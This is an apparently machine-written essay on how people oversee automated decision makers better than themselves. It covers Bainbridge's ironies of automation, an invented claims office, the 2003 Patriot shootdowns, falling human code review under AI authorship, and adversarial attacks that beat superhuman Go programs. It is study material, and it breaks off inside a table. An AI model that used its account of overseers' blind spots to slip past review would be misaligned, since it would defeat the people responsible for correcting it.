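# Human monitoring of automated decision makers that outperform people

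## The person who supervises an automated decision maker

An automated decision maker is a system that selects an action or a verdict itself, using either written rules or a model trained on past cases. Examples include an autopilot and the software that accepts or declines card payments. Organisations usually make a person, the overseer, responsible for noticing and correcting the system's wrong decisions. The overseer can usually also override the system, which means replacing its decision with their own. The difficulty is that the system often decides better or faster than the overseer, which is commonly why the organisation bought it.

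### From acting to watching

Operators in process plants, which produce chemicals or electricity in a continuous flow, became supervisors of automation early. Such a plant has many controllers, each of which holds one quantity, such as a temperature, at a target value called the set point. Nimmo (2007), in *What is a supervisory system?*, describes the start-up of a polymer process, during which the material changes and the set points have to change too. Operators used to adjust them by hand and often overcompensated, which disturbed the process further. The computers of the early 1970s had very little memory and few outputs, but they could change set points, so they took over this work. The operator stayed in the control room to plan ahead, monitor the whole process and step in when something unusual happened.

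In aviation, the fastest tasks were automated first. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a report for NASA, describe aircraft control as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop consists of the small, rapid corrections that prevent Dutch roll, a swinging oscillation. People are usually too slow to make these corrections, so a built-in device makes them, and the crew does not regulate it. The next loop is moment-to-moment steering, which the pilot can do by hand or leave to the autopilot. Navigation comes after that, and by 1980 a crew with advanced equipment could program much of it before the flight. Wiener and Curry expected that pilots would always make the slow, outermost decisions, such as where to land when the planned airport is out of reach, partly because of legal liability and social pressure.

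Cockpit automation had respectable motives. Wiener and Curry report that human error accounted for more than half of aircraft accidents, as causes are usually assigned, and that a 3% saving in fuel could have meant a 23% rise in profits for one large American carrier. But a pilot whose autopilot does the steering becomes, in their words, "a monitor and supervisor". The Boeing 707 had 188 different warnings and caution alerts to monitor, and the later 747 had 455. Nobody seems to have deliberately designed the new job. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, later quoted researchers at two NASA centres who described an "inadvertent change in the role of the pilot", who had become more of a monitor and less of a commander.

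*Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) describes similar proposals for air traffic control. Controllers would stop continuously watching and steering each aircraft, and software would alert them when it detected a possible collision. Sheridan, an engineer and psychologist at MIT, doubted that a controller would have time to drop another task, understand the situation, decide what to do, and contact the aircraft.

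The role is no longer limited to people who work with physical machinery. A caseworker who used to decide claims, and is now responsible for decisions software makes, is in much the same position as the plant operator. So is anyone who uses an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps without a person dictating each one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that these agents ask for permission as they work, so a user who only wanted a task done also has to oversee it. Airlines train their pilots to monitor automation, but someone who starts a coding agent to fix a bug takes on the role without such training. The European Union's AI Act, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, makes human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems and expects the overseer to be able to spot anomalies, interpret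 outputs and override them.

### Bainbridge and the ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of what goes wrong with this role. It is a five-page "Brief Paper" in the control-engineering journal *Automatica*, revised from a talk at a conference on man-machine systems in Baden-Baden in September 1982. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who knew control rooms first-hand. As a research assistant at Oxford in the early 1960s, she followed an operator around a paper mill, noting everything he did and the information available to him. She later studied how operators managed the electricity supply to steel-making furnaces.

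In a 2017 tribute that borrows the title of Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch sets her paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Investigators had found operator errors among the causes, and managers, designers and regulators wanted to remove human operators from such systems. Bainbridge was among those who explained why that would make matters worse. Strauch also places her in the tradition of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on operator error, but Bainbridge has firmly rejected that. By November 2016, Google Scholar listed 1,800 works that cited Bainbridge's paper, about three times as many as cited Wiener and Curry.

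Bainbridge wrote chiefly about the process industries and took some examples from the flight deck. In the plants she described, automation was partial. A computer might handle normal running and shut-down while people handled start-up and anything abnormal. She defined an irony as a set of circumstances that leads to the "direct opposite" of what one would expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, credit her with the idea of a solution that enlarges the problem it was meant to solve. That idea fits much of what she describes but is narrower than her definition, because an outcome can be the opposite of what people expected without anything having got worse.

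Bainbridge starts with the designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so tries to remove him. She observes that designers make errors too, and that these can be a major source of operating problems, though the people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them. The designer also cannot remove the operator completely, because the operator still has to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator may end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for any of them.

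Bainbridge sorts the operator's remaining work into two tasks. The operator must monitor the automatic system and, if it is not working correctly, either call someone more experienced or take over. Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process and enough understanding to diagnose the fault. HFES, the professional society for human factors research, has published a longer list, in which a supervisor plans, programs the automation, monitors it, diagnoses problems, intervenes and learns from experience. A supervisor who programs the system can change its future behavior, whereas one who has only Bainbridge's two tasks must catch each mistake as it occurs.

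An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then, ironically, asks the operator to check that the system is doing the job well. Bainbridge concluded that nobody could check whether such a system's decisions are right in real time, meaning before they take effect or while their effects can still be stopped.

This problem is easy to confuse with a more familiar one from the same paper, that operators lose skills they no longer practise. Mitchell and colleagues mean this loss of skill when they apply Bainbridge to AI agents. The two problems often occur together, but more practice, which might restore a lost skill, would not help an overseer whose skills are intact and who is still, at his best, a worse judge than the system he is watching.

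### An invented claims office

Arguments about overseers are easier to follow with a numerical example. Suppose an insurer runs a claims office. The office and all its figures are invented, and the arithmetic is simple enough for anyone to redo.

The office's system decides whether to pay or refuse 10,000 claims a day. It gets 1% of them wrong, which is 100 mistakes a day. A human examiner takes ten minutes over a claim and gets 5% wrong. Examiners would have made about 500 mistakes on the same claims, so the insurer had a good reason to buy the system. The 100 mistakes that remain each day are a good reason to have somebody watch it. The natural candidate is one of the examiners, who knows the work.

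The two percentages do not show whether the examiner and the system make mistakes on the same claims. If both misread the same badly scanned invoices, the examiner will approve exactly the decisions that need correcting. An examiner who is less accurate on average may still be a useful check if they can easily judge the claims the system tends to get wrong.

### How to count mistakes

A system's error rate is the share of its decisions that are wrong, which is 1% in the claims office. To tell which decisions are wrong, somebody needs the ground truth, meaning the fact or later outcome that shows whether a decision was right. If the system refuses a claim for water damage because the damage looks old, and a month later the claimant produces a plumber's dated invoice for a burst pipe, the invoice is the ground truth. Such evidence will not always turn up, and it is more likely to turn up after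 a wrongful refusal than after a wrongful payment, because claimants have good reason to dispute the first and keep quiet about the second.

A checker, whether a person or a machine, looks at the system's decisions and flags the ones that seem wrong. Two figures describe how well it does this. Its hit rate is the share of wrong decisions that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of right decisions that it flags. Take a checker with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, values with no significance beyond the arithmetic. One day at the claims office then looks like this:

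| | Decision is wrong | Decision is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 60 (hits) | 198 (false alarms) | 258 |
| Checker lets it pass | 40 (misses) | 9,702 | 9,742 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Although the false-alarm rate is only 2%, fewer than a quarter of the flags point to a real mistake, because there are far more right decisions than wrong ones. The office also doesn't see the whole table. It knows only that the checker flagged 258 decisions and passed 9,742. To divide either number into right and wrong, it would need to know which decisions were actually right. The 40 misses are among the passed decisions, which nobody has any particular reason to review.

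Both kinds of failure have caused accidents. Wiener and Curry describe a DC-9 taking off from Denver that had reached about 150 knots when a false stall warning began to shake the control column. Nothing else was wrong with the aircraft. Its airspeed and angle were normal, and both pilots had met false stall warnings on take-off before. With a split second to choose, they believed the warning and abandoned the take-off. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, which severely damaged it and injured some people.

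In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were busy with a landing-gear light that had failed to come on, and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft descended slowly into the ground on a clear night, with all its instruments available to the crew. The cockpit recorder picked up an altitude alert that the crew missed, which shows that a correct warning helps only if somebody acts on it.

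### Where a check can go

An organisation can place its checks at different points, and where it places them determines how much time the checker has and what flagging a problem can still achieve.

An approval gate is a point at which an action waits until a person agrees to it. Sheridan's scale of automation has nine levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. The approval gate is level five, where the computer carries out its recommendation if and when the human approves. At level six, the human has a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead. The two can look nearly identical on a screen, but if the overseer is away, only the level-six action goes ahead.

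An audit examines decisions, or the process behind them, after they have taken effect. The claims office might pull 50 of last month's files and have examiners work through them without hurry. An audit comes too late to stop the decisions, unless the office can reverse them, but the examiners can wait for ground truth.

A fixed limit is a preset boundary that automatically blocks or stops the system when the system crosses it. The office could bar the system from paying out more than a certain sum on any one claim. Bainbridge recommended automatic shut-down for processes that are simple and cheap to stop, but noted that this excludes aircraft in flight.

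A machine checker is a second automated system that examines the decisions of the first. The alarms on an automated plant are an early, simple form. The ground proximity warning system in airliners is closely related, though it monitors the aircraft's path whether a pilot or an autopilot is flying. Congress made it compulsory in 1974, and Wiener and Curry report that the number of aircraft flown into terrain then fell dramatically. They also report that pilots often denounced the system because it gave so many false alarms.

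## Why each decision cannot be checked as it is made

Bainbridge's case against real-time checking takes up only a few sentences of her paper, and it leaves one step unstated. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. An organisation installs an automatic system because the system does the job better than the operator.
2. If people can fully specify the decisions in advance, a computer can make them faster than the operator, take more factors into account and apply more exact criteria.
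3. To confirm that a decision follows the rules, the operator has to apply the same rules to the same information before the decision takes effect.
4. The operator is slower, weighs fewer factors and applies criteria less exactly, so he cannot finish that work in time.
5. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly.

The conclusion depends on the third step, which Bainbridge leaves out. This step assumes that checking a decision means working out the answer again independently. The argument therefore does not apply to answers that take far less work to confirm than to find, such as a completed sudoku.

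The system's speed, more than its superiority, stops the operator from checking each decision in time. A system might outperform its operator only because it never gets tired, and a rested operator with enough time could then check it well. But if a system were a thousand times faster than its operator, he couldn't keep up even if it made worse decisions than he did. The system's superiority affects how much his disagreement is worth once he has reached it.

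Bainbridge also notes that the operator has to know what correct behaviour looks like. This is not obvious in a batch process, where the variables must follow a particular path over time. She thought that special training or displays could provide this knowledge, but they would not give the operator the time to use it.

### Following the rules and deciding well

Checking a decision can mean asking whether the system followed its rules or whether the decision was a good one. Bainbridge's conclusion, as she words it, is about whether the system followed its rules.

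Suppose the claims office's system works by written rules, and one rule is to refuse any claim for water damage made more than 30 days after the damage. A claimant who has been in hospital reports a burst pipe after 45 days, and the system refuses to pay. An examiner can confirm in seconds that the system followed its rule, but cannot determine from the rule whether the insurer should have refused this claimant.

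Checking whether a decision followed the rules also requires rules to check against. Bainbridge's argument covers decisions that somebody has fully specified. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) contrasts the programmed automation of the mid-20th century, whose logic people could read and change, with systems that derive their decisions from data and are often opaque. A model trained on the insurer's past claims would contain no 30-day rule that anybody wrote. It would contain many numbers, adjusted during training until the model's verdicts fitted those claims. An engineer could confirm that the computer had multiplied the numbers correctly, but the examiner still wouldn't know whether the decision about the burst pipe was right. She would have to form her own view of the claim.

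Only part of Bainbridge's argument applies to such a model. The model is still faster than the examiner, but its superiority no longer follows from people being able to specify the decision, so somebody has to measure it, as the insurer did when it compared 1% with 5%. The overseer is also worse off than Bainbridge's operator in one respect. Given unlimited time, a person can settle whether a system followed written rules, but can form only a second opinion about a learned model's decision until the ground truth is known. For language models there may be no ground truth, because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, a long text or a piece of code often has no single correct version to compare it with.

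### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, and its software classifies the objects its radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had argued in 1992 for caution with the automatic mode. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

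The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming directly towards them. The battery sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

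The software had followed its rules. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement when they fired, and found no negligence. So even if the crew could have rechecked every rule within the minute, they would have confirmed the classification.

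The crew needed information from outside the rules to see that the decision was a bad one. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew's only link to headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose identification equipment had failed. Crews had also learned to react quickly and trust the system. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying objects, but nobody had added this to the operators' training.

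Bainbridge calls the monitor's task impossible, which seems slightly too strong for this case. A crew cannot remake the decision in a minute, but if they know what the system tends to get wrong, they might have time to hesitate. According to the board, if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the Tornado had really been a missile, the same delay might have killed the crew.

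On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 over central Iraq. Accounts of how this happened differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's version, in which operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each group's report made the other groups more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch.

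Hawley says that radar interference had produced a false missile track. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. On this account, the precaution failed because the officer did not realize what the system would do next.

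The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile, so even a very small chance of misclassifying an aircraft could lead to a death. The board wanted operators to have more control over the system, but acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would require the largely automatic operation that had suited this war poorly.

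### What delay, staff and displays can relieve

The three advantages in Bainbridge's second step, speed, number of factors and exactness, do not all respond to the same remedies.

A system that decides too quickly for a person to check can be made to wait. Bainbridge writes that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them at a rate, and by methods, that the person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to the point where the disagreement began. An organisation that limits the computer in this way loses some of the performance it paid for, and may do worse than with no computer. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which performance fell when operators had a computer to help them, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check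 the computer.

Some decisions cannot wait for approval. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific authorisation. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get authorisation, so the new rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily there were no more missiles to intercept.

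Extra staff can divide separate cases among themselves, but they cannot extend the deadline for any one case. Nine more operators in the Tornado crew's control station would still have had only one minute. Extra people also help little if they all see the same misleading evidence, as the operators did in Central Command's account of the F/A-18.

The number of factors is also partly a problem of time, because a person who cannot hold forty facts in mind at once can still work through them on paper, given enough time. Bainbridge observes that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in sooner decides on minimal information. More staff can divide the reading, so that one examiner takes the medical file and another the policy, but someone still has to weigh the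 findings together, and the system may do that better than a person.

Displays are useful when the overseer lacks a particular fact, such as what else is in the sky. Bainbridge was less hopeful about displays that show operators the correct values. Operators will not watch a screen on which failures rarely appear, and a computer that can work out the correct values might as well compare them with the actual values itself.

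Exactness is the easiest of the three to relieve, if the rules are written down. A display can show the permitted range next to the actual reading, which is simple when the range is fixed and harder when it shifts throughout a batch. Most of the work is in designing the display. Extra staff help little, because ten people's rough impressions of a temperature are less exact than a thermometer reading. For a learned model, there may be no criterion to display. And where the criteria themselves are bad, as they were for the Tornado, a more exact check only makes the monitor more confident in a wrong decision.

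### Too many decisions for the reviewers

No single claim at the claims office is urgent, but there are 10,000 a day. If re-deciding each claim takes ten minutes, the office would need about 209 examiners working eight-hour days to re-decide them all, as many as it would need without the automated system. If it employs ten, they have about 29 seconds for each claim.

The office could hold each decision until an examiner had spent the full ten minutes checking it. Ten examiners would get through 480 claims a day, and the queue would grow by 9,520 a day. After five days, 47,600 claimants would be waiting. A delay gives a checker time to review one fast decision, but it cannot help when decisions keep arriving faster than people can review them. The office would have to hire more examiners, leave most claims unchecked or find a quicker way to check. If confirming a decision took two minutes,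 42 examiners would be enough.

Software companies face this problem in practice. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the shared code. The change can normally wait a day, and the company can assign more reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output with AI within twelve months.

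In April 2026 the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly figure of 21.2 from early 2025. By then the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Their total number had grown 3.1 times and the number of people reviewing them only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The changes were longer too, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61. Review changed as follows:

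| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may still have read that code, but it is hard to believe that they read twice as much with the same care. AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. But the company kept up mostly by letting work bypass its human reviewers.

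The code did not visibly get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The AI tools may have written code that seldom needed correcting, or their mistakes may not have surfaced yet. The tools produced more code than the reviewers could keep up with, but the study did not compare that code with what the reviewers would have written.

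This was one company, with no limit on its spending on AI tools, and human review has not declined everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects from 224 organisations. In those projects, the human review rate for pull requests without traceable AI use stayed at about 80%. The rate for those with traceable AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. The rate fell most for heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", from about half of their pull requests in early 2024 to fewer than 30% later.

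Using AI to review code does not seem to solve the volume problem either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on developer interviews and survey answers, finds no evidence that it does, though its correlations cannot establish cause. One reason may be that AI reviewers produce their own comments, which 89% of the developers reported checking for validity.

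## What a judgement that a decision looks acceptable can detect

An overseer who has no time to re-decide a case can still ask whether the verdict seems reasonable. Bainbridge thought that when an operator cannot check decisions in real time, an organisation can only expect them to watch the computer "at some meta-level" and decide whether its decisions are acceptable. But she argued that if the organisation uses a computer because human judgement and intuition are not good enough for these decisions, the operator has only that same judgement with which to accept or reject them. She concluded that the monitor's task was impossible.

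### Whether the task is impossible

Checking whether a decision is acceptable often takes a different judgement from making it. Suppose an automated insurance claims system pays £40,000 for a stolen bicycle. The right figure depends on the bicycle's age and the terms of the policy, and the examiner reviewing the claim may not know it. But she knows that it isn't £40,000, so she can reject the system's answer without having one of her own.

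Bainbridge was also writing about work for which human judgement is inadequate, whereas many organisations automate work that people do adequately but slowly. The claims examiner, who gets 95% of her cases right, may still judge some recognisable type of claim, such as those with handwritten receipts, better than the automated system does.

Bainbridge's conclusion does hold where the overseer has only her own weaker opinion to go on. If the system refuses a claim for a back injury and the examiner would have paid it, one of them is wrong, and judging by their records, it is probably the examiner. So nobody can catch every wrong decision by judging whether it looks acceptable. The number an overseer can catch depends on how many leave evidence beyond her own opinion.

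### Evidence that does not require a second answer

The simplest evidence to use is an amount outside a plausible range, as with the bicycle payment. The examiner can also compare cases. If the system pays for one flooded flat and refuses an identical flat next door under the same policy, at least one decision is wrong, although the comparison does not show which. Other sources may help, such as a weather record with no storm on the day a storm supposedly took the roof off. Some decisions have visible effects, such as a burst of complaints from one town. The office can also build a track record for the system by sampling old decisions and finding out which were right.

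All of this evidence has gaps. A system can be consistent and still make the same mistake every time. People complain after a decision has taken effect, and seldom about overpayments. A system's track record covers its decisions in general and may be little guide to the unusual one an examiner is reviewing.

Philosophers have studied a similar problem among people. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust when he has no opinions on the subject, or none he is confident enough to use. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper, describes two ways to choose: assess the issue yourself, or assess the reliability of the people giving opinions. It calls the first extremely unpromising, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. An overseer faces a similar choice between re-deciding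 and meta-level monitoring, for much the same reason.

Goldman lists five sources of evidence, not all of which apply to a machine: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice has trouble judging even a human expert's argument, because many of the statements in it are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only someone with the expertise can tell whether they are true. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, the novice still has some evidence of who knows more. Goldman is warier of quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. A claims system that outputs only "pay" or "refuse" gives the novice no argument to judge. A language model can argue fluently for almost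 any verdict, so its fluency should count for very little as evidence that the verdict is right.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they did not form their opinions independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Similarly, a second copy of an office's claims system will agree with the first even when the first is wrong, and a different model trained on the same past claims may share many of the same mistakes.

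Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because certifiers approve trainees who have mastered the methods and facts the certifiers consider fundamental. A machine's nearest equivalent is a test result or a regulator's approval, and its value depends on how closely the test cases resemble the real ones. Interests can also affect a machine indirectly. The claims system has no salary or reputation to protect, but the insurer gains from refusing claims, and that interest may have shaped the past decisions a model learned from.

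Track records are the one source of evidence that can be better for a machine than for a person. The office can run its system on a thousand old claims in an afternoon and compare its verdicts with what was later discovered about each claim, a test few human experts would agree to take. The test works only if the office knows the truth about those claims and the system has not already learned from them.

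The overseer also differs from Goldman's novice, who is not a party to the dispute. When the examiner disagrees with the system, she is both one of the two experts and the person who decides between them. If she measures the system's reliability by how often it agrees with her, she will count her own mistakes against it.

### Which mistakes leave evidence

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, point out that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, as well as on the overseer's ability and the interventions available to her. Mistakes at the claims office might differ like this:

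| Mistake | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Gross fault | £40,000 for a stolen bicycle | The verdict and the claim |
| Inconsistency | One flooded flat paid, its identical neighbour refused | Both files side by side |
| Plausible but wrong answer | A recent back injury refused as an old one | New facts, or re-deciding the claim |
| Correct pursuit of the wrong aim | A hospital patient refused under the 30-day rule | A view about what the rule should achieve |

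Bainbridge thought that sudden, complete failures are relatively easy to identify, but she warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a developing failure by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly, for example, a controller that holds the level steady will keep opening the inlet valve, and the level will look normal until the valve can open no further. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to watch for unusual movements in the variables they control. She also cited research on vigilance which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. A person monitoring the system can therefore miss even an obvious fault.

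Even an alert examiner will miss most inconsistencies if she sees one file at a time. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which someone, such as a developer, studies the system's behaviour over many cases. A month's totals, for example, may clearly show unequal treatment of two groups that no single file reveals.

Bainbridge's pessimism is most justified when a wrong answer is plausible. The refusal of the back injury claim is within the normal range, similar claims have also been refused, and the stated reason makes sense. To detect the mistake, the examiner would have to find out something new or work through the medical file herself.

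Suppose that 5 of the office's 100 daily mistakes are gross faults, 15 are inconsistencies and 80 are plausible wrong answers. An overseer who found all of the first 20 and none of the rest would have a hit rate of 20%. Now suppose the supplier fixes those 20. The system's error rate falls from 1% to 0.8%, and the overseer's hit rate falls to zero, though she is working just as she did before. The split is invented, but a change in this direction is plausible, because people tend to report the faults they can see and engineers tend to fix the faults that are reported. As a system improves, its overseer may have less and less to find, and the remaining mistakes may be the ones she is least able to recognise.

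If the office counts mistakes by comparing verdicts with its own rules, the hospital patient's refusal is not one of the 100 mistakes, and anyone who objects to it is objecting to the rule.

### Accuracy and aims

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use "error" for both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They use signal detection theory to analyse how people detect these errors. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given the same apparent evidence. An examiner who flags every claim has a hit rate of 100% but no sensitivity. Langer and colleagues find the theory straightforward to apply to inaccuracy, but applying it to unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness.

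Suppose the claims system refuses 15% of claims from the north of a city and 10% from the south, because northern claimants more often lack receipts. The system may be fair if fairness means giving the same verdict on the same evidence, but it is unfair if fairness means equal refusal rates in the two districts. The office cannot settle which standard is right by waiting for a fact like the plumber's dated invoice.

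People can therefore keep authority over what a system should aim for even after it becomes more accurate than they are. The system's 1% error rate measures how well it meets the insurer's chosen standard, but is no evidence that the standard is a good one. The examiner is five times as likely as the system to misjudge a claim, but that does not weaken her objection to a rule that turns a man away for having been in hospital. Bainbridge expected people to remain involved in automated systems partly because "criteria other than efficiency" matter. For example, she thought the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

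This reply to Bainbridge is limited by what the examiner knows. She can object to the hospital patient's refusal only if she knows that he was in hospital, and the system may have more of the facts than she does. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues list access to the relevant information, the power to intervene and suitable intentions among the conditions for effective oversight.

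The reply is weaker still when people agree about the aim but disagree about how to achieve it. If the insurer drops the 30-day rule, it will pay more of the honest people who claim late, but it may also attract more fraud and have to raise everybody's premiums. Two people who both want fair payments and low premiums could disagree about the rule because they expect different amounts of fraud. An overseer in this position may sincerely believe she is defending a value when she is mostly predicting how much fraud there will be. If the system predicts fraud better than she does, her authority over aims gives her no reason to prefer her own guess.

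It is also unclear why whichever examiner is on duty should have this authority. The insurer's directors, its regulator and its customers all have some claim to decide what the office should aim for. Even if an examiner's own standard is right, substituting it for the company's in individual cases can create inconsistencies that somebody else then has to find.

### A strong move that looked like a mistake

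In the board game Go, the aim is not in dispute, because both players want to win. They take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every point next to it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake (Google DeepMind, 2026), but it turned out to be decisive. Google Arts & Culture describes one commentator double-checking his screens in case something had gone wrong. Lee had assumed that AlphaGo was merely a machine calculating probabilities, but he said this move changed his mind (Google DeepMind, 2026).

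The commentators' first reaction was a false alarm, in the sense used for the claims office. An overseer who shared it and could override AlphaGo would probably have replaced the move with a worse one. The commentators relied on a plausible range based on how strong players normally play. Such a range works for bicycles, because their prices don't depend on how good the claims system is, but it works badly for a player better than those whose games defined it. That player's best ideas can fall outside the range as easily as blunders can.

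Even the final result may not settle whether a decision was right. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) reported that an early AlphaGo move in the fifth game "looked like a mistake" but might have been an effective new idea. AlphaGo won that game, but a strong player can win after a bad move, so the win is only weak evidence about any one of the 280 moves.

### Blunders that an amateur can recognise

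Later experiments had the opposite result. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far better than any person. The adversary practised against fixed copies of KataGo and could use KataGo's neural network to predict its replies. Trained with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version well above the best human standard. It otherwise plays poorly, and amateurs beat it.

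The adversary first forms a small group of stones for KataGo to surround. KataGo's surrounding stones form a large ring, which the adversary then encircles from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. An overseer who relied on this estimate would learn of the problem too late to do anything about it.

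Searching through possible continuations before each move helped KataGo only somewhat. Wang and colleagues measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines. At 10 million visits a move, which would take over an hour even on high-end home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

People can understand this blunder. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) describe the attack in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* as consistent enough that people can copy it and easily teach novices to defend against it. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough of an advantage for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

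An amateur who knew about the ring could therefore be a useful check on KataGo, despite having no hope of beating it in a normal game. This is good evidence against the claim that a weaker judge has no standard for accepting a stronger one's decisions. The amateur only needs to see that the ring is running out of free points, and KataGo's superiority in the rest of the game doesn't change that. The commentators on move 37 had no comparable fact and relied on their sense that strong players do not play there.

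But ordinary use did not reveal the weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. People learned to recognise the pattern after an automated search had found it. Consulting another program might not have helped either, because the same attack works on several other leading Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. These programs resemble Goldman's clones in this respect, though different teams built them.

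Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training. The researchers also put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the program trained against that attacker, and they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. They then trained new attackers against each:

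| Defence | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Added ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
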